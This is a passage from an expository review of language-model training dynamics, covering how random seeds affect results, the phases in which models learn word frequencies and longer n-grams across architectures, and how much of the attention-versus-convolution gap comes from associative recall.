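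The timing of learning was fairly consistent across seeds. Most measures began to move away from chance around step 1,000 and came close to their final level around step 10,000. van der Wal and colleagues distinguish an initial phase between these two steps from a "critical" phase between steps 10,000 and 100,000. They assign most of the learning to the critical phase in a heading, but give the range of the initial phase in the text below it. The results they describe fit the earlier range better.

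Two of the fifty runs, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters, went wrong. Their loss spiked suddenly, and they were the only runs whose final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the mean for their size. A laboratory that trained this model only once, with either seed, would have underestimated what a model of that size could achieve with that data, and could not have detected the problem from the final scores alone. Ten runs at this size are too few to estimate the failure rate reliably.

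To study these failures, the researchers summarized each checkpoint's weights with statistics such as their overall size. They then used a hidden Markov model, which divides a sequence into a few recurring states, to assign each checkpoint to one of five states. Healthy runs passed through the states in order, but the two outliers departed from that order well before their benchmark scores fell.

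At 410 million parameters, the number of checkpoints in each state predicted final accuracy with an $R^2$ of 0.99. This result warrants caution because it comes from ten runs, two of which had failed. At the other sizes, $R^2$ ranged from 0.03 to 0.75. The five counts have a fixed total, so they act as four free predictors, which would give an average $R^2$ of about 0.44 with ten runs of pure noise. The method also needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict accuracy reliably, which is too late to save much computing time.

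Even without the two outliers, the runs at 410 million parameters varied more than those at 160 million. The standard deviation of the step at which a run changed state was at most about 1,600 steps at 160 million parameters, but it exceeded 20,000 steps for three of the four changes at 410 million. Seed variation in small models may therefore not reliably predict seed variation in larger ones.

### Where seeds agree, token by token

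Benchmark answers show only which option a model ranked first. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the models' full predictions instead. For a given context, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two runs $\theta$ and $\theta'$ and averaged it over pairs of seeds:

$$D(x_{<i}) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta,\theta'}\left[\sum_{x} p_\theta(x \mid x_{<i}) \log \frac{p_\theta(x \mid x_{<i})}{p_{\theta'}(x \mid x_{<i})}\right].$$

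The sum covers every token in the vocabulary. Suppose that after "I like my coffee with cream and", one run gives "sugar" and "honey" a probability of 0.5 each, and another gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence from the first run to the second is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.2) \approx 0.22$ nats. This is the average amount by which the second run's surprisal would exceed the first run's if the next token were drawn from the first run's predictions. The paired loss gap uses only the token that came next, so it can be zero at a position even when the two runs assign different probabilities to every other token.

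Earlier studies correlated the surprisals of two runs, but this can be a misleading measure of how similar their predictions are. Two untrained models give nearly equal probabilities to all tokens, so their predictions are very close, but the small deviations from equal probability are noise, so the correlation is near zero. Two models that rank tokens by frequency, one much more confidently than the other, have a correlation near one even though their probabilities differ.

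Fehlauer and colleagues applied the measure to five of the ten Pythia seeds at each size, on 4,662 tokens of held-out text. The distance between seeds went through four phases.

| Phase | Training steps | Distance between seeds | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | Almost constant | Nearly equal for all tokens |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | Falls quickly | Close to word frequencies |
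| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | Rises quickly | Begin to depend on context |
| Slow reconvergence | From 2,000 | Falls slowly in larger models | Make more use of distant context |

The loss fell throughout, so during the third phase the models improved even as they became less alike. For example, two models that have learned only word frequencies make the same mistakes. If one then learns half of the contexts in a text and the other learns the other half, both improve, but their predictions now differ in every context. Their predictions converge again only as each model learns the half it missed.

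Predictions from different seeds converged again faster in larger models. In the smallest models they hardly did, and were about as far apart at the end of training as at the start. The estimate for the 410-million-parameter model may even understate convergence, because the five chosen seeds include seed 3, one of the two failed runs, which appears in four of the ten possible pairs at that size.

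The last phase begins at about the time models start to benefit more from long contexts. Fehlauer and colleagues link this to induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, and suggest that these heads may stabilize training. The learning-rate warm-up, during which the size of each weight update increases, could also explain the timing, since van der Wal and colleagues place its end at around step 2,000 as well. Fehlauer and colleagues acknowledge that the warm-up could have influenced the phases. Training with a longer or shorter warm-up would help separate the two explanations.

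Once the models began to use context, the distance between their predictions depended strongly on the kind of token. The predictions stayed fairly close when the next token was frequent, but when it was rare they diverged sharply and ended further apart than before training. They also diverged more for nouns, verbs and adjectives than for determiners, pronouns and prepositions. Frequency and word class overlap, as in the invented example of the first section, but a regression that included both supported the separate results. Seeds agreed well on tokens with very low final surprisal, while their level of agreement was similar for tokens anywhere from 1 bit to more than 8 bits.

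The pattern was similar on BLiMP, a benchmark of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. MultiBERT, a set of models that fill in missing words, also showed the last two phases, but it has no checkpoints from the early steps where the first two would appear. The next section covers whether agreement between seeds follows the same course in other architectures.

These results matter for comparisons that group paired gaps by kind of token. If an architecture does better on rare nouns, its advantage is on the tokens where repeated runs disagree most. The disagreement at single tokens may average out over thousands of nouns, because one seed will be better on some and worse on others. To check this, the mean gap for the whole category has to be computed separately for each pair of seeds.

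### Dividing the variance among its sources

When a study repeats its runs with different seeds and different settings, a mixed-effects model can estimate how much each contributes. Hagmann and colleagues start from a score $Y$ on one test sentence $s$ under one setting $r$, and divide its variance into three parts:

$$\sigma^2(Y-\mu) = \sigma_s^2 + \sigma_r^2 + \sigma_{\text{res}}^2.$$

The first part is due to differences between sentences, the second to differences between settings, and the rest includes any interaction between the two. Further sources, such as the seed, each add a term. From these they compute a reliability coefficient,

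$$\varphi = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_\Delta^2},$$

where $\sigma_\Delta^2$ is the sum of all the parts other than the sentences. A high value means that an item's score depends mostly on the item and little on how someone happened to train the model.

Properties of the data enter as ordinary coefficients. With $d$ for the readability of a text or the rarity of its words, and $I_c$ equal to 1 for the new system and 0 for the baseline,

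$$Y = \beta + \beta_d d + (\beta_c + \beta_{cd}\, d)\, I_c + b_s + \varepsilon.$$

The coefficient $\beta_{cd}$ shows whether the new system's advantage grows or shrinks with $d$, and $b_s$ is the random effect of the sentence.

The approach was tested on a published method for fine-tuning BART, a language model, to summarize news articles. The method penalizes changes that would make the model forget its earlier training, and a *hyperparameter* (a setting the developer chooses) called $\lambda$ controls the strength of the penalty. The system was trained with three values of $\lambda$, two kinds of random noise and five seeds, 30 combinations in all. Three versions of ROUGE measured how much the generated summaries overlapped with reference summaries, including ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, and ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of adjacent words.

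On ROUGE-1, the best run of the new method beat the best run of plain BART, 44.41 to 44.09, but over all 30 combinations plain BART won, 44.15 to 42.21. The choice of $\lambda$ was responsible, accounting for 8% to 28% of the variance across the three versions of ROUGE, while the seed accounted for only 0.2% to 0.7%. On ROUGE-2, the best run's advantage also came mostly from articles that were easy to read and used common words, which made up less than a quarter of the dataset.

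The seed contributes a negligible share of the total variance, as Hagmann and colleagues report, but it can still matter when the difference between two systems is small. The total includes large differences between articles, which cancel when both systems summarize the same articles. The seed's variance for ROUGE-1 is 0.00012 on a scale from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of about 0.011, or 1.1 points. That is more than three times the 0.32 points by which the best new run beat the best baseline. However, five seeds give only a rough estimate, and plain BART varied by less than 0.2 points over 18 seeds.

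### A training-size effect that appeared at one seed

A single seed can easily produce a convincing trend, as happened in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (Hoque and Hossain, 2026). The paper describes a system for a competition in which a model sees an image and three statements and must pick the true one. Hoque and Hossain fine-tuned a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters on training sets of four sizes, always with seed 42. They then repeated all four runs with three new seeds, keeping the examples in each set the same.

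| Training examples | Error at seed 42 | Mean error at seeds 13, 73 and 101 | Standard deviation over those three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4.9% | 3.97% | 0.12 |
| 2,348 | 3.9% | 4.03% | 0.31 |
| 2,600 | 3.5% | 4.07% | 0.31 |
| 3,000 | 4.0% | 4.07% | 0.38 |

At seed 42, error falls steadily up to 2,600 examples. (The run with 3,000 is not a clean comparison because interruptions restarted its shuffled data.) The drop from 2,000 to 2,348 examples is statistically significant by the usual standard. Resampling the 1,000 test items gives a 95% interval of −2.0 to −0.1 percentage points for the change. With fresh seeds, the trend disappears. The interval is correct, but it only shows whether these two trained models would differ on other test items.

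Three fresh seeds are too few to rule out an effect from the extra data. Between 2,000 and 2,600 examples, error changed by −0.1, +0.5 and −0.1 points at the three seeds. The 95% interval for the average change is about −0.8 to +1.0 points, so a modest benefit remains possible. The standard deviation across seeds is also uncertain, because adding the run at seed 42 to the other three at 2,000 examples raises it from 0.12 to about 0.48 points.

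There is much stronger evidence that fine-tuning helps. Every fine-tuned run, at any size and seed, had an error below 6.2%, the lowest error achieved by prompting without fine-tuning.

### The cost of repeated runs

Researchers rarely repeat pre-training runs because they take so much compute. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters for lack of computing power. Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, and all Pythia models were trained on the same number of tokens. By that rule, the 45 new runs together used at most about half as much compute as one run of the 12-billion-parameter model.

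Training larger models takes so much compute that researchers may use several seeds only for their main comparison. In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) tested whether a short warm-up on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets, improves a model's later training on ordinary text. One run with 3 billion parameters and 21 billion tokens took about 1,136 GPU hours. Their experiments at that size used 1.07 trillion tokens, equivalent to about 51 such runs, or 58,000 GPU hours. Running everything with three seeds would have added roughly 116,000 GPU hours. They used three seeds only to compare bracket warm-up with no warm-up at 3 billion parameters on one data mixture, and ran every other configuration once.

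For those other configurations, Yamaguchi and colleagues call a gain stable if its mean exceeds its standard deviation across the checkpoints in the second half of training. This guards against a chance result at one checkpoint but not against a favorable seed, because all the checkpoints in a run share the same seed.

The bracket warm-up produced a stable gain on BLiMP in only one of twelve combinations of model size and data, raising the score of a 1-billion-parameter model by 4.1 points. The baseline in that comparison scored 74.3%, below both the 500-million-parameter baseline (77.3%) and the 3-billion-parameter baseline (77.6%) on the same data. A warm-up on ordinary text raised the score by almost as much, 3.7 points. The baseline run most likely scored low because of its seed, though only runs with new seeds could confirm this.

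The broader finding, that the bracket warm-up improves general benchmark scores, has better support. The bracket warm-up did better than the warm-up on ordinary text in 10 of the 12 combinations. Repeating a comparison across sizes and datasets gives some of the same protection as repeating it across seeds, since chance differences between runs should not favour the same warm-up every time. However, this repetition cannot show whether any one combination is an exception.

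A single run is enough to support a claim about the model it produced. For example, a large test set can settle which of two finished models performs better. One run can also prove that a result is possible, such as a model of a given size learning a task. Attributing a difference to architecture, data or size also requires an estimate of the seed's effect. That estimate can come from repeating the key setting with different seeds, or from repeating a smaller model, at the risk that larger ones vary more. If the difference is several times the spread between seeds, as with fine-tuning in the image competition, one run per condition may be sufficient. If it is about the same size as the spread, the cause remains unknown, however many tokens the test contains.

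## Do different architectures pass through the same phases?

Chang, Tu and Bergen trained only transformers, whose predictions came to resemble single-word frequencies first and longer n-grams later. This order might have been specific to transformers. In a NeurIPS 2025 paper, Michaelov and colleagues found the same order in all the models they tested. These included two other architectures, two different training corpora, and sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters.

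### How the design separates the factors

The study covers 1,418 model instances, each of which is one model at one checkpoint.

| Models | Architecture | Parameters | Training corpus | Seeds | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, five smaller sizes | Transformer | 14M to 410M | The Pile | 10 per size | 300 billion |
| Pythia, five larger sizes | Transformer | 1B to 12B | The Pile | 1 per size | 300 billion |
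| Open-GPT2 | Transformer | 117M and 345M | OpenWebText | 4 per size | About 210 billion |
| Parc-Pythia | Transformer | 160M | OpenWebText | 6 | About 2 billion |
| Parc-Mamba | State-space model | 130M | OpenWebText | 6 | About 2 billion |
| Parc-RWKV | Recurrent network | 169M | OpenWebText | 6 | About 2 billion |

Michaelov and colleagues trained the 18 Parc ("parallel architecture") models themselves, in parallel and on the same text. These models provide the cleanest comparison of architectures, but they do not share every setting. Where possible, each architecture kept the settings its own developers had used, so a difference between Parc-Mamba and Parc-Pythia could come from the learning rate, for example, rather than the architecture.

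Comparing the original Pythia runs isolates the effect of size, because models of different sizes saw the same data in the same order. No two groups of models differ only in their training corpus. The closest pair is Pythia at 160 million parameters and Parc-Pythia, which have the same architecture and size, but Pythia trained on four times as many tokens per step and about 150 times as many in total.

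These mismatches would be a serious problem for a finding that the groups differ, but they matter less for a finding of similarity, because several uncontrolled differences are unlikely to cancel out and leave the same order of phases in every group. The evidence on architecture is still a small part of the total, since Mamba and RWKV account for only 120 of the 1,418 instances (12 training runs with 10 analysed checkpoints each).

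### The NaWoCo test words

Michaelov and colleagues built a dataset called Natural Words in Context (NaWoCo) to test the models on text they had not seen. They started with 250,000 sentences from FineWeb, a large corpus of web pages. Each sentence had more than five words, began with a capital letter, contained no other capitalised word, and scored low on a toxicity classifier. They then discarded any sentence that occurred in either training corpus.

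They then picked one word at random from each sentence, in fifth position or later, cut the sentence off there, and repeated the search with the shortened version. Finally, they kept only words that were a single token for every model. This left 77,999 words for fitting the regressions, 39,474 for validation, and 40,980 for testing.

The search removes exact copies, so a model cannot do well on an item just by memorising that sentence. A slightly reworded copy could still get through. The filters also make the test words easier and more uniform than those in ordinary text, because the ban on capital letters excludes names and the single-token rule favours common words. Fehlauer and colleagues found that predictions differ most between seeds on rare tokens, so agreement between models on NaWoCo probably overstates their agreement on a typical web page.

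### Experiment 1: one heuristic at a time

In the first experiment, Michaelov and colleagues computed the log-probability that each checkpoint gave to each test word and correlated it with several simple predictors, which they call heuristics. Five of these are the word's n-gram log-probabilities, for $n$ from 1 to 5, based on counts from the model's training corpus.

The other heuristic is the word's similarity in meaning to the words before it. This uses fastText, a method that represents each word as a vector so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. With $\vec{w}$ for the vector of the test word and $\vec{c}$ for an average of the vectors before it, the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

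$$s = \frac{\vec{w}\cdot\vec{c}}{\lVert\vec{w}\rVert\,\lVert\vec{c}\rVert}.$$

They tried two published sets of vectors, one from Wikipedia and one from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. They also tried a plain average and one that gives later words more weight, which made little difference.

In every group of models, the correlation between the models' predictions and word frequency peaked first, followed by the correlations with 2-grams, 3-grams, and so on. As the correlation with longer n-grams rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, so the predictions moved away from word frequencies. Small models' predictions eventually matched longer n-grams about as well as large models' did, but stayed closer to word frequencies and other short n-grams.

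A model whose predictions resemble word frequencies can be wrong when the context calls for an uncommon word. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021) tested whether a small GPT-2 model assigned a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one. On three types of grammatical contrast where a unigram model fails, the GPT-2 model's accuracy started at 0%, compared with 50% for guessing, and rose later in training.

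### How much agreement a correlation of 0.93 implies

Michaelov and colleagues also correlated the Parc models' log-probabilities with each other. The correlation was at least 0.93 at every checkpoint from step 80 onward, both between seeds of one architecture and between architectures.

At step 80 this is not very informative, since all the models are still close to predicting word frequencies. It means more at step 4,000, the end of training, when their predictions also depend on context. Even then, a correlation of 0.93 leaves room for substantial differences. Suppose the log-probabilities from two models have a standard deviation of 3 nats each. The paired gap between them then has a standard deviation of

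$$3\sqrt{2(1-0.93)} \approx 1.1 \text{ nats}.$$

On a typical word, one model could therefore give the correct answer about three times as much probability as the other does. Correlation also ignores any constant difference, so it would be exactly 1 if one architecture's surprisal were 0.04 nats lower on every word. The result shows that largely the same words are hard for these architectures, but they may not predict those words equally well.

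It also doesn't show whether Mamba or RWKV models trained from different seeds diverge and then converge again, as Fehlauer and colleagues found for Pythia by comparing full predictions.

### Experiment 2: three heuristics together

The heuristics overlap. For example, similarity based on the Common Crawl vectors correlates with word frequency at 0.67 to 0.69, and similarity based on the Wikipedia vectors at 0.34 to 0.35. In the first experiment, Common Crawl similarity appeared to matter more and peaked at the same time as frequency, but frequency alone could have caused this. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the method behind the Common Crawl vectors represents rare words poorly, which would make those words seem less related to their context than they are.

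The second experiment therefore puts three heuristics into one regression for each checkpoint:

$$\log p(w_i \mid \text{context}) = \beta_1 \log \hat{p}_1(w_i) + \beta_5 \log \hat{p}_5(w_i) + \beta_s s_i + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $\hat{p}_1$ and $\hat{p}_5$ are the unigram and 5-gram estimates and $s_i$ is the similarity. All the variables are *standardised*, meaning that each has its mean subtracted and is then divided by its standard deviation. If $\beta_1$ is 0.8, a word whose log-frequency is one standard deviation higher has a predicted log-probability 0.8 standard deviations higher, provided the other two heuristics stay the same.

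The coefficients passed through three phases in every model.

| Phase | Word frequency ($\beta_1$) | 5-gram probability ($\beta_5$) | Similarity to context ($\beta_s$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rises sharply from about zero | Falls slightly below zero | Rises |
| 2 | Falls | Rises sharply | Dips slightly near the start with the Wikipedia vectors, less or not at all with Common Crawl |
| 3 | Levels off | Levels off | Levels off |

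With frequency and 5-gram probability held fixed, most of the difference between the two versions of similarity disappeared, and the coefficient on similarity remained positive to the end of training. Frequency and short word sequences therefore do not fully explain why models assign higher probability to words related to their context.

The timing of the phases varied. Larger Pythia models generally entered them earlier than smaller ones, but for Open-GPT2 the smaller size entered them first. Models trained on OpenWebText generally entered the phases in fewer steps than Pythia, even though each of their steps contained only a quarter as many tokens. If timing depended only on how many examples a model had seen, these models should have needed about four times as many steps as Pythia. The number of weight updates, or some other setting that differs between these groups, must also affect the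 timing.

### A lasting preference for frequent words?

The coefficient on word frequency fell in the second phase but never reached zero. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that models give frequent words too much weight relative to their 5-gram probability, even late in training.

The regression is weak evidence for "too much" because it estimates 5-gram probability with Stupid Backoff, which multiplies the estimate by 0.4 for each word dropped from the context. If every sequence from two to five words is missing, the estimate is $0.4^4 \approx 0.026$ times the word's frequency, so the 5-gram predictor for those words is log-frequency minus a constant. The estimate must back off at least once for every test word in fifth position, because the shortened sentence is then a five-word sequence, and the filters guarantee that it occurs in neither corpus.

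The 5-gram estimate is thus a noisy measure of what the previous four words imply. As in Westfall and Yarkoni's ice cream example, part of the effect of those words may show up in the coefficient on frequency. Even an ideal predictor would rely on frequency when longer sequences are too rare to give good estimates. One could test whether a model relies on it too heavily by checking whether frequent words occur less often than the model's probabilities imply.

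### What the explained variance means

The regression fits best at the peak of the first phase, where $R^2$ is between 0.86 and 0.98, depending on the model. After the peak, $R^2$ falls sharply and levels off, but never drops below 0.5, even for the largest models. It is below 0.5 only at the very start of training, up to step 128 for the smallest Pythia model, step 64 for the next smallest, and step 32 for all others. $R^2$ is almost the same on the validation words, which were not used to fit the regressions.

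Explained variance therefore peaks at 98% when the models have learned little beyond word frequencies and are still poor at predicting text. For a finished large model, three simple numbers explain at least half of the variation in its log-probabilities, which is still a lot for a network with billions of parameters.

After the peak, the fit falls furthest in the largest Pythia models. Michaelov and colleagues think these models have begun to use more complex cues. As evidence, they note that the larger models begin to outperform the smaller ones during the same phase on five benchmarks, which cover areas such as science questions, grammar and predicting the last word of a passage.

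A falling $R^2$ has other possible explanations. The cues might be simple ones that the regression omits, such as sequences of six or seven words. The relationship might also stop being linear. Large models' predictions might also contain more variation specific to one run, but this is less likely because Fehlauer and colleagues found that seeds of larger models converge more after the early steps, at least up to 410 million parameters. Above that size, this study has only one Pythia seed per size, so nobody can check whether the unexplained part is the same across runs.

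Benchmark scores mostly rose only after the models had learned 5-grams. On the paper's poster, Michaelov and colleagues ask to what extent learning 5-grams is a necessary step. The order alone cannot answer this, because a model gets better at many things as it trains, and some will come first without being needed for the others.

### N-gram counts from the wrong corpus

The regressions described so far used *matched* n-gram counts, which came from the corpus the model was trained on. Michaelov and colleagues also fitted every regression with *unmatched* counts, using OpenWebText counts for the Pythia models and counts from The Pile for the others. The phases and the fit hardly changed.

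This result suggests that the phases do not depend on having exactly the right counts, but it also weakens any claim about the effect of training data. If counts from a corpus that the model never saw predict its behaviour equally well, the regression mostly reflects regularities that the two corpora share. Most of these are probably regularities of written English, such as "the" being common and "of the" usually being more common than "because of". Michaelov and colleagues write that models "overfit" to n-grams, which they count in the model's own corpus, but the fit would then not by itself show the influence of that corpus.

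The two corpora also contain some similar text. According to *The Pile* (2021), which introduced the larger corpus, 10% of that corpus by weight is OpenWebText2, a successor to OpenWebText, and another 18% is text from Common Crawl. The test words also come from web pages, the kind of text in which the two corpora are most alike.

To isolate the effect of the corpus, one would need to look at words for which the two sets of counts disagree. Suppose a word is ten times as frequent in The Pile as in OpenWebText. If models learn the statistics of their own corpus, a model trained on The Pile should tend to give that word more probability than a model trained on OpenWebText. The paired gap makes this testable over all the words at once:

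$$\log p_{\text{Pile model}}(w_i) - \log p_{\text{OWT model}}(w_i) = \alpha + \beta\left[\log \hat{p}_{\text{Pile}}(w_i) - \log \hat{p}_{\text{OWT}}(w_i)\right] + \varepsilon_i.$$

Anything the two corpora share cancels on both sides. A clearly positive $\beta$ would link a difference in training data to a difference in predictions. The models, code and data needed to estimate $\beta$ are already public.

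That would still be a correlation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that the strongest evidence would come from deliberately changing the training data, which researchers rarely do at realistic scale because of the cost.

### Does the prediction task set the order?

Michaelov and colleagues infer from the similarity across sizes, corpora and architectures that the task of predicting the next word may be the largest influence on the phases, "and perhaps the decisive one". Their design cannot establish this, because all their models were trained on that task. The models also all learned from English text and by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the loss. Any of these shared conditions could explain the similarity.

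Experiments that vary the training task suggest that it does not determine which phases a model passes through. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) trained a BERT-like model, which fills in missing words using the text on both sides, on a collection of children's stories. They then measured its loss on three altered versions of the stories, which preserved only dependencies involving at most 3, 9 and 33 tokens at once, respectively.

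On the version limited to three tokens, the loss hardly changed after about 10,000 steps. On the nine-token version it levelled off after about 30,000, and on the 33-token version it was still falling at 100,000. The model finished learning the simple dependencies first, as next-word predictors do. Rende and colleagues found the same order in a small GPT model.

Image classifiers also learn simple statistics before complex ones. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) found that they first rely on simple statistics of the pixels, such as means and covariances, and use more complex ones only later. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) confirmed this with other image classifiers and proved a connection to text. If each token is represented as a vector with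 a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, n-gram frequencies are equivalent to the moments of those vectors. Means and covariances are also moments, so learning short n-grams before long ones is the text version of the same pattern.

Belrose and colleagues also tested Pythia models on artificial text generated from unigram or bigram frequencies. Loss reached its early low point sooner on unigram text than on bigram text. The seed made very little difference, and a much longer learning-rate warm-up of 14,300 steps did not consistently change the shape of the curves. The warm-up is therefore unlikely to be why the models learn short n-grams first, although this test doesn't show whether it affects how far models trained from different seeds diverge.

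Biderman and colleagues suggest another possibility in their position paper, which is that networks may simply favour patterns that occur disproportionately often in the data. Most data may also be easy to describe with simple statistics, either by nature or because of how people collect it. Under this explanation, a model learns word frequencies first because every occurrence of a word provides evidence about it, whereas a particular five-word sequence may occur once in a billion tokens.

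Stupid Backoff, which only counts word sequences and uses no neural network or gradient descent, would go through something like these phases. With a small corpus, it finds almost none of the longer sequences and falls back on word frequencies. As the corpus grows, it finds more pairs, then more triples, then longer sequences. Any system that learns English from examples would probably learn which words are common before it mastered five-word sequences, so the agreement between transformers, Mamba and RWKV is weaker evidence about these architectures than it first seems.

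An experiment by Rende and colleagues partly separates simplicity from frequency. They generated artificial sequences from a formula that contained only four-token interactions. A three-layer network still learned the best two-token approximation first, then the best three-token one, and finally the full pattern. However, they had designed the network so that each added layer let it relate more tokens, and simpler approximations still captured part of the data, so the experiment doesn't rule out the explanation based on frequency.

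The training task probably does affect the details of the phases. A next-word predictor sees only earlier words, so the simple statistics it can use are n-grams of the preceding text, while a BERT-like model can also use the words that follow. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) trained recurrent networks and transformers on the same corpus, with one version of each that reads only the preceding words and another that reads the words on both sides. Comparing n-gram phases across these four models would help separate the effects of task and architecture, since the two vary independently while the text stays the same.

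### Small models and single sentences

Michaelov and colleagues acknowledge that they covered only a small range of model sizes and amounts of training data outside transformers. Their Mamba and RWKV models have fewer than 170 million parameters and were trained on less than 1% as many tokens as the Pythia models. In transformers, the effects of size were clearest late in training, when the larger models moved further from simple word frequencies. The study did not test whether a Mamba model with several billion parameters would do the same.

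The training text and test words are mainly or entirely English. Biderman and colleagues criticise the common habit of generalising from models of English to all language models. Their concern applies here because, in a language with freer word order or longer, more variable word forms, a given sequence of five words recurs less often, which could delay or weaken the shift from frequency to 5-grams.

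The test items also limit what the comparison of architectures could have found. Each item is a single sentence, cut off at the test word, with no preceding text. A transformer's direct access to earlier tokens should matter most when a word repeats something from much earlier in the text, and NaWoCo contains no such cases.

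## How much of an architecture gap comes from recalling earlier text

NaWoCo lacks words that repeat something from earlier in a document, and these can account for much of the performance gap between architectures. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024) used the same text to train transformers and several alternatives that need less compute. They attributed 82% of the average performance gap to tokens that complete a rare word pair already present in the context.

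### Attention and gated convolutions

A language model has layers that combine information from different positions in the text, usually through a weighted sum. In simplified form, the output at position $i$ is

$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\, v_j,$$

where $v_j$ is a vector that represents the token at position $j$. In attention, the weight $w_{ij}$ depends on how well the contents of the two positions match, so the model can draw on a relevant earlier token wherever it occurred. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, which makes long texts expensive.

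In a *convolution*, the weight depends only on the distance between the positions, $w_{ij} = k_{i-j}$, and $k$ stays the same for every text after training. This takes less compute but is less flexible. A *gated convolution* also multiplies the result, element by element, by another transformed copy of the input, so the content of the text has some influence on the output.

Arora and colleagues compared attention with three gated convolutions (H3, Hyena and RWKV) and with a convolution that has no gating. RWKV is usually described as a recurrent network, but they show that it can also be written as a gated convolution. They trained all five architectures at roughly 70, 160 and 360 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of The Pile, and trained attention and Hyena again at 1.4 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, for a total of 17 models. Every model used the same tokenizer and saw the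 data in the same order. The sizes match only roughly, since the medium transformer has 125 million parameters and the medium gated convolutions have 158 to 169 million, which should favour the convolutions.

The results are given in *perplexity*, which is $e$ raised to the mean surprisal in nats. A perplexity of 10 is the uncertainty of choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. The best gated convolution trailed attention by 2.14 points at the smallest size, 0.59 at the medium size and 0.35 at 360 million parameters. The gap of "up to 2.1" points in the paper's summary refers to these best gated convolutions. RWKV trailed by 3.1 points at the smallest size.

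### Finding the tokens that call for recall

*Associative recall* means retrieving something the text has already linked to a cue. In one passage from The Pile, the restaurant name "Maison Bergey" reappears after more than 700 tokens. After "Maison", an attention model correctly predicted both tokens of "Bergey", while an RWKV model of about the same size predicted other tokens.

Labeling millions of tokens by hand is impractical, so Arora and colleagues used a rule. They count a token as an "AR hit" if it completes a bigram that already appeared in the context and that appeared at most 1,250 times in the 10 billion training tokens. The frequency limit excludes pairs like "of the", which a model can complete from what it learned in training. By their count, AR hits make up 6.4% of the validation text.

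The rule misses recall that does not repeat the exact words, as when a writer says that an iPhone was too expensive and later describes another phone as "much cheaper". It also includes repeated pairs that a model could have predicted from grammar or general knowledge alone.

Arora and colleagues tested whether the convolutional models were simply bad at rare bigrams, which AR hits involve by definition. They plotted perplexity against a bigram's frequency in training, separately for bigrams that had and had not occurred earlier in the text. The models trailed attention on rare bigrams only if the text had already contained them, and the gap grew as the repeated bigrams became rarer. At about 350 million parameters, Hyena trailed attention by 1.85 perplexity points on all AR hits, but by 12.0 points on those whose bigram had occurred only once in training.

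### How the share comes to 82%

Take a convolution as model A and attention as model B, so that the paired loss gap is positive where attention did better. If a fraction $p$ of the tokens are AR hits, the mean gap splits into two parts:

$$\bar\Delta = p\,\bar\Delta_{\text{hit}} + (1-p)\,\bar\Delta_{\text{other}}.$$

The share of the gap due to AR hits is the first part divided by the total, with a cap at 100%:

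$$\text{share} = \min\left(\frac{p\,\bar\Delta_{\text{hit}}}{\bar\Delta},\ 1\right).$$

The share of the gap attributed to associative recall (AR) is the fraction that would close if the convolution model matched the attention model on AR hits and nothing else changed. Unlike a regression coefficient, it does not control for other features.

For example, H3 at 360 million parameters has a perplexity of 4.81 on AR hits, compared with 1.98 for attention. The difference in surprisal is $\ln 4.81 - \ln 1.98 \approx 0.888$ nats. On all tokens, the perplexities are 10.38 and 9.44, a difference of 0.095 nats. The published perplexities imply that $p$ is about 7%, slightly more than the stated 6.4%. With $p$ at 7%, AR hits account for $0.07 \times 0.888 / 0.095 \approx 65\%$ of the gap, close to the published 65.8%. With 6.4%, they would account for 60%.

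The table gives the published share for each gated convolution, with its overall gap to attention in perplexity points in parentheses.

| Architecture | About 70M parameters | About 160M | About 360M |
|---|---|---|---|
| H3 | 63.2% (2.79) | 88.4% (1.05) | 65.8% (0.94) |
| Hyena | 60.8% (2.14) | 100% (0.59) | 98.2% (0.63) |
| RWKV | 57.9% (3.11) | 100% (0.63) | 100% (0.35) |

The nine shares average 81.6%, which rounds to the reported 82%.

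The three values of 100% are capped. For RWKV at 360 million parameters, the AR hits contribute 0.046 nats to an overall gap of 0.036, an uncapped share of about 126%. The share exceeds 100% because RWKV did slightly better than attention on the other tokens.

The published share of 98.2% for Hyena at 360 million parameters does not match the published perplexities, from which the share works out to about 72%. Correcting this figure alone would lower the average to about 79%.

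The average also gives all nine models equal weight, regardless of the size of their gaps. Weighting each model by its gap lowers the AR hits' share to about 73%, because the smallest models have the largest gaps and the lowest shares.

### What the share depends on

*Measuring and Improving Recall in Convolutional Language Models*, an earlier workshop paper (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023), reported a share of 76% from 14 models. It used the same formula and limit of 1,250 occurrences as the later paper, and had the same results for Hyena and RWKV at the medium size. The average must have changed because the later paper added other models or replaced earlier runs. For instance, the smallest gap at 360 million parameters was 0.94 points in the workshop paper and 0.35 in the later one.

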